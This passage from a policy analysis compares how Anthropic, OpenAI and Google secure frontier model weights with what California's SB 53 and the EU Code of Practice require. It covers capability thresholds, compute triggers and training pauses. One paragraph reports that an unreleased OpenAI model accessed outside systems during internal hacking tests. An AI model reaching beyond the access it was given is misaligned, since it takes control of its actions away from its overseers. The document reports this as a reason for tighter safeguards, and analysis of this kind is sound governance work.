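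Designation could bring a model like o4-mini into the class, but it cannot protect the weights during training, because the scientists and the Commission need evidence of what the model can do. California's SB 53 has no equivalent process for adding or exempting individual models. A large developer must include a harmless model in its framework if training took more than 10^26 operations, and the state cannot add a dangerous model that took 9 × 10^25.

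## How developers set weight security themselves, and where the laws fit

A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations may still get strong protection, because the leading developers have their own rules for guarding weights. These rules depend mainly on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that a developer tests for, and hardly at all on training compute. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

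| Developer | Trigger for stronger security | Protection that follows | Required before training? | Main change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate AI research | Its existing "ASL-3" protections or better; SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry | No general requirement | Dropped its promise to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors do |
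| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Security controls that OpenAI chooses | Safeguards during development, but only at Critical | Published a separate framework for legal compliance |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | SL2+, SL3 or SL4, with exceptions | Where Google considers it appropriate | Raised the level for misuse from SL2 to SL2+ |

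### What makes a developer strengthen its security

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its current protections, ASL-3, are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that all developers have security roughly at SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by intelligence services. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of misuse.

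This split dates from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now says it cannot commit on its own to what it recommends for the whole industry. But it promises to delay development if it has a model that can automate AI research and a clear lead over competitors, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

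OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, notes that High triggers security controls but that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical.

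That gap has since become urgent. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. During the pause, the company strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. If a model reaches a threshold before its developer has decided how to respond, the developer must work out its defences while the weights are already on its machines.

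Google recommends a security level for each of its critical capability levels. It recommends SL2+ for a model that gives serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. SL2+ is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google recommends SL3 if its use of a model substantially accelerates AI progress, and SL4 if the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* identifies SL2+ as one of the two main changes in the April 2026 update.

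Google recommends a lower security level for models that could help with hacking than one might expect. It accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that defenders can automate too and that the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation. Google may also use less security than it recommends if it matches what other developers give similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. But it says its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels.

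Meta's and xAI's policies are less specific. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared several developers' 2025 policies with the EU's Code of Practice. It found that Meta gave examples of safeguards but prescribed no fixed set, and that xAI described general measures, such as filters and safety training, without tying them to its thresholds.

None of these policies requires a developer to build new defences before every training run. But a company that already guards a dangerous model can train the next one behind the same defences, so its weights are protected from the start. The risk of building defences too late is greatest at a company that has never had a dangerous model, or whose next model needs much stronger protection than its last.

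### Compute as a signal to test again

Developers have used compute to decide when to test a model, then used the test results to decide how much security its weights need. From October 2024 until it was rewritten in 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training.

Suppose the developer in the example follows its model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations with one trained on 2.2 × 10^26, using methods that are twice as efficient. Effective compute has risen fourfold, so the developer has to run the full tests. It needs stronger security only if the tests show a more dangerous ability or cannot rule one out. The six-month limit covered improvements that take little compute, such as better tools or a short round of fine-tuning.

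Anthropic also tried to use compute to predict danger. Its first policy, from 2023, asked for a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for models trained with more effective compute than the one tested. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods could not produce confident predictions of this kind. It dropped the figure in October 2024. This matters for the EU's Code of Practice, which bases a provider's security partly on the abilities it expects a model to have. If a leading laboratory could not predict how much more dangerous a model with six times the compute would be, there is even less reason to trust a newcomer's forecast.

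The fourfold trigger now appears only in the history at the end of Anthropic's policy. Instead, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds further analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Google still considers a model's size, along with its origins and test scores, when deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment. OpenAI states in its compliance framework that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

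### Protection before proof: ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic's first use of ASL-3 is the best-documented case of a developer strengthening security before its tests showed that it had to. Anthropic published its plans in October 2024. Employees would lose permanent access to the weights and would need a hardware authentication device, a stated reason and approval to get temporary access. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly, and staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to detect intruders who opened them.

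That month, Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If the evidence was unclear, the stronger safeguards would apply.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, then the company's most recent model, did not need ASL-3, but Anthropic began to implement the standard because it expected that a model it would soon release might need it. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the new protections. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established this. Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the new measures limited the traffic leaving Anthropic's systems.

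METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think alongside Opus 4 as models whose developers adopted safeguards because the models *might* have reached a biological threshold.

Anthropic acted early relative to its test results but not relative to the risk of theft, because the weights of Opus 4 were on its machines throughout training and the company announced the full standard only at release, though it had said in 2024 that many of the planned controls were already in place. SB 1047 would have required adequate protection before training began. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, Opus 4 was above both the EU's and California's compute thresholds.

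Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet shortly before using it. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

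This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a weak reason to leave these insiders out. An employee who steals the weights and posts them online gives everyone a copy without safeguards. The developer cannot take back the published file, whereas it can fix a jailbreak once it finds out about it. The episode also shows that a company that writes its own standard can change it just before it becomes binding, though Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons.

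### A training run delayed for security

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to other projects, including alignment work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

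In November, Anthropic improved its defences before there were any new weights to steal, which is the order that SB 1047 would have required. The pauses earlier that year were reactions to what the companies' models had already done. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks.

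No current law made Anthropic wait. SB 53 allows a developer to start training as soon as it has published a framework, whatever level of security the framework describes. Anthropic promises a delay in two cases in its own policy, but neither appears to have applied, since Amodei gave neither as a reason. In other circumstances, the company says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

If such a delay left the example developer's 20,000 chips idle for six weeks, it would waste about 20 million GPU-hours, or $40 million at the prices used earlier. In practice the developer would use many of the chips for other work, but even a small part of that sum exceeds SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This suggests that a developer will sometimes give up much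 more for security than it could lose in California penalties.

Six weeks is still short for security work. In that time, a company can cut the number of people with access or tighten its limits on outgoing data, but it can hardly rebuild a data centre. Outsiders also can't tell from the length of the delay which attackers the weights are now protected against.

The harshest criticism concerned the pace of AI development more than the weights. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. His group, the AI Futures Project, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. A six-week delay falls far short of that, but it could still be worthwhile for security because it may make a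 model much harder to steal.

### The documents published for SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep their legal commitments in a separate document from their main safety policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects model weights, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic said the framework was for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

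In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. In it, OpenAI promises to protect unreleased weights with "encryption (at rest and in transit), continuous monitoring, and access controls". The access controls include multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. Only authorised staff can reach the weights through internal interfaces, which limit the rate of access. OpenAI also screens its employees and contractors, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default.

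These promises go well beyond the passwords and access log that might satisfy SB 53. OpenAI also follows the Code closely, using almost the same headings for protecting weights, hardening interfaces, countering insiders and checking that security works. The EU's more detailed rules have therefore shaped a document that California can enforce.

But OpenAI does not name the attackers that these measures are meant to stop. The Code requires providers to name them, and OpenAI may have done so in the fuller version for the AI Office, since the public document is only a summary. Californians can learn from the summary that more than one person must approve access to the weights, but not whether the measures would stop a criminal syndicate or an intelligence service.

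Having separate documents also limits what SB 53 can enforce. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its SB 53 framework, but not merely for breaking a more ambitious voluntary policy. In December 2025, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its most important voluntary commitment, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It did so openly and gave its reasons, but SB 53 could not have stopped it. A developer that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary policy could still be liable under the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

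### How practice compares with the law

| | Developers' own policies | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Stronger security when tests find a dangerous ability or cannot rule it out | Framework from the first day of training | From the start of pre-training, in the Commission's view |
| Strength | ASL-3, or SL2+ to SL4 with exceptions | Whatever the developer promises | Enough to stop the attackers a provider should expect |
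| Breadth | Any dangerous model, but only at companies with a policy | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Proof | Mostly the developer's own reports | Published framework; no audit | Documents for the AI Office, with fines for false information |

The most detailed comparison of company practices with EU rules predates the final Code. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched companies' public documents for passages describing practices similar to the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies. They listed separately the measures for which they found fewer than three. The study did not assess legal compliance.

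The result supports the view that the Code mostly wrote down what some developers already said they did. But a company can describe a practice without following it, and the result covers only five companies. The count also gives equal weight to vague and precise sentences about access controls.

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' policies with the measures in the Code. Anthropic's was the clearest about which attackers its security covered, though the institute found that it described its measures as broad outcomes rather than steps that someone could check. OpenAI offered only illustrative examples. Google named RAND's levels but did not specify the measures for each. The institute found no public safety framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

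Parts of this comparison are now out of date. Google now gives examples of the measures behind SL2+, and OpenAI has published its compliance framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and treats weight security as one of the elements they share.

Verification is still the weakest part of developers' practice. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk report only when the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information from its public version, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not on whether the results were good. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the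 risk reports but found that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI uses outside audits, including SOC 2 Type II, in which an accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such an audit is better evidence than a promise, and could show, for example, that everyone who opened the weights had the required approvals. But it tests the controls the company chose, so it cannot show that they would stop a foreign intelligence service.

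In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws requiring audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's. He says that Anthropic has begun working with some. If these evaluators can see access records as well as models, they could notice, for example, that 300 engineers can copy weights that only 20 should be able to reach. None of the legal powers described earlier gives a regulator that kind of inside access.

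### Where a compute threshold adds something

A weight-security law with a compute threshold mostly requires what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it expected the law to formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. The three companies' models will usually exceed the threshold, and their security is already stronger than anything SB 53 clearly requires. The law adds a penalty for them if they break the promises in their compliance documents.

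A threshold matters more for a company that has no security policy of its own. Suppose a new laboratory trains its first model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. It has no earlier model to test, no inherited defences and no voluntary commitments. If it plans to offer the model in Europe, it would know before training, from the EU's threshold, that it will need security. The same would be true under SB 53 if the laboratory had enough revenue, but new laboratories usually don't.

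A threshold can also help when an established developer's next model will be much more dangerous than its last. In principle, a capability policy can cover this case too. METR's sample framework calls for SL3 before a company *develops* a model that succeeds half the time at hacking problems that take a human expert eight hours. But the company must then predict which training run will produce that ability. Planned compute is a poor measure of danger, but it is harder to dispute than a forecast of what a model will be able to do.

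The two approaches conflict when a model's training compute is a poor guide to its abilities. If the example's model turned out to be harmless, Google's policy would treat it as an acceptable risk for further development and release, with no special security level. Under SB 53, the developer's framework would still have to cover the weights. This costs little if the model shares a well-guarded data centre with others, but it could be wasteful for a company with only one model. A capability policy would require strong security for a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, even though the model would fall below both compute thresholds.

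Google's exceptions conflict more directly with the Code. Suppose the example's model hacks at an expert level and a rival has an equally capable closed model with weak security. Google's policy would let a developer consider whether its own security matches the rival's. The Code excuses a provider only if anyone can download a model at least as capable. Google has a point, since a thief who can easily steal the rival's model gains little from a second one. But if each company treats the other's weak security as a reason not to improve, both models stay exposed, and the thief has two chances to steal a model with expert hacking skills.

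The Code and developers' own standards are also likely to conflict over insiders. The Code requires every provider to include insiders, even sophisticated ones, among the attackers its security should stop. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, so a provider that relied on that standard might fall short of the Code. Anthropic says it uses separate documents where legal requirements go beyond its policy, so its own security may well cover sophisticated insiders.

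### Developers' objections to binding standards

Anthropic and Google both argue that one company's restraint achieves little on its own. Anthropic fears that if it paused development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google believes its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them.

This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises and for a law that binds every developer. But the law would have to set the standard itself. SB 53 lets each company choose its own, so a developer that spends heavily on security still competes with one that does not. The argument is also weaker for security than for other precautions. If a company refuses to train a dangerous model, a rival may take its place in the market, whereas guarding the best model in the world denies thieves something they can't get elsewhere.

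Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy weakened an incentive to build protections early. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes their original purpose as a "forcing function". If a company isn't allowed to train a more capable model until certain protections exist, its staff have a strong reason to build them quickly. For much of this work, Anthropic now sets public goals and grades itself on them. GovAI judged that honesty about what a company can do is better than promises it won't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A legal deadline before training, like SB 1047's, would restore the pressure without requiring any company to act alone.

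Developers also object to fixed lists of measures. Anthropic found specific lists for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to state which attackers a developer should be able to stop. Google similarly follows RAND's goals rather than its detailed benchmarks. The usual reply is that a broad goal is hard to enforce. Anthropic partly agrees, conceding that one developer's idea of good protection may differ greatly from another's. It proposes that third parties decide whether each developer's argument is adequate. That is closer to the EU's approach than to California's, because under the AI Act the Commission can reject a provider's reasoning.

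Google's objection about the burden of security is harder to dismiss, because security that slows every researcher can also slow work on safety. But most of the harm from a theft would fall on others, so even a well-meaning developer that sets its own level of security will tend to choose too little.

Anthropic's public position on regulation has become more demanding. In December 2025 it asked for a federal transparency law with light, flexible standards. By November 2026, Amodei also wanted testing and auditing, and thought states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that complying with AI laws should not shield a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. For weight security, this would close part of the gap in SB 53, because a developer that kept every modest promise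 in its framework but had a dangerous model stolen could still be sued by the people harmed.
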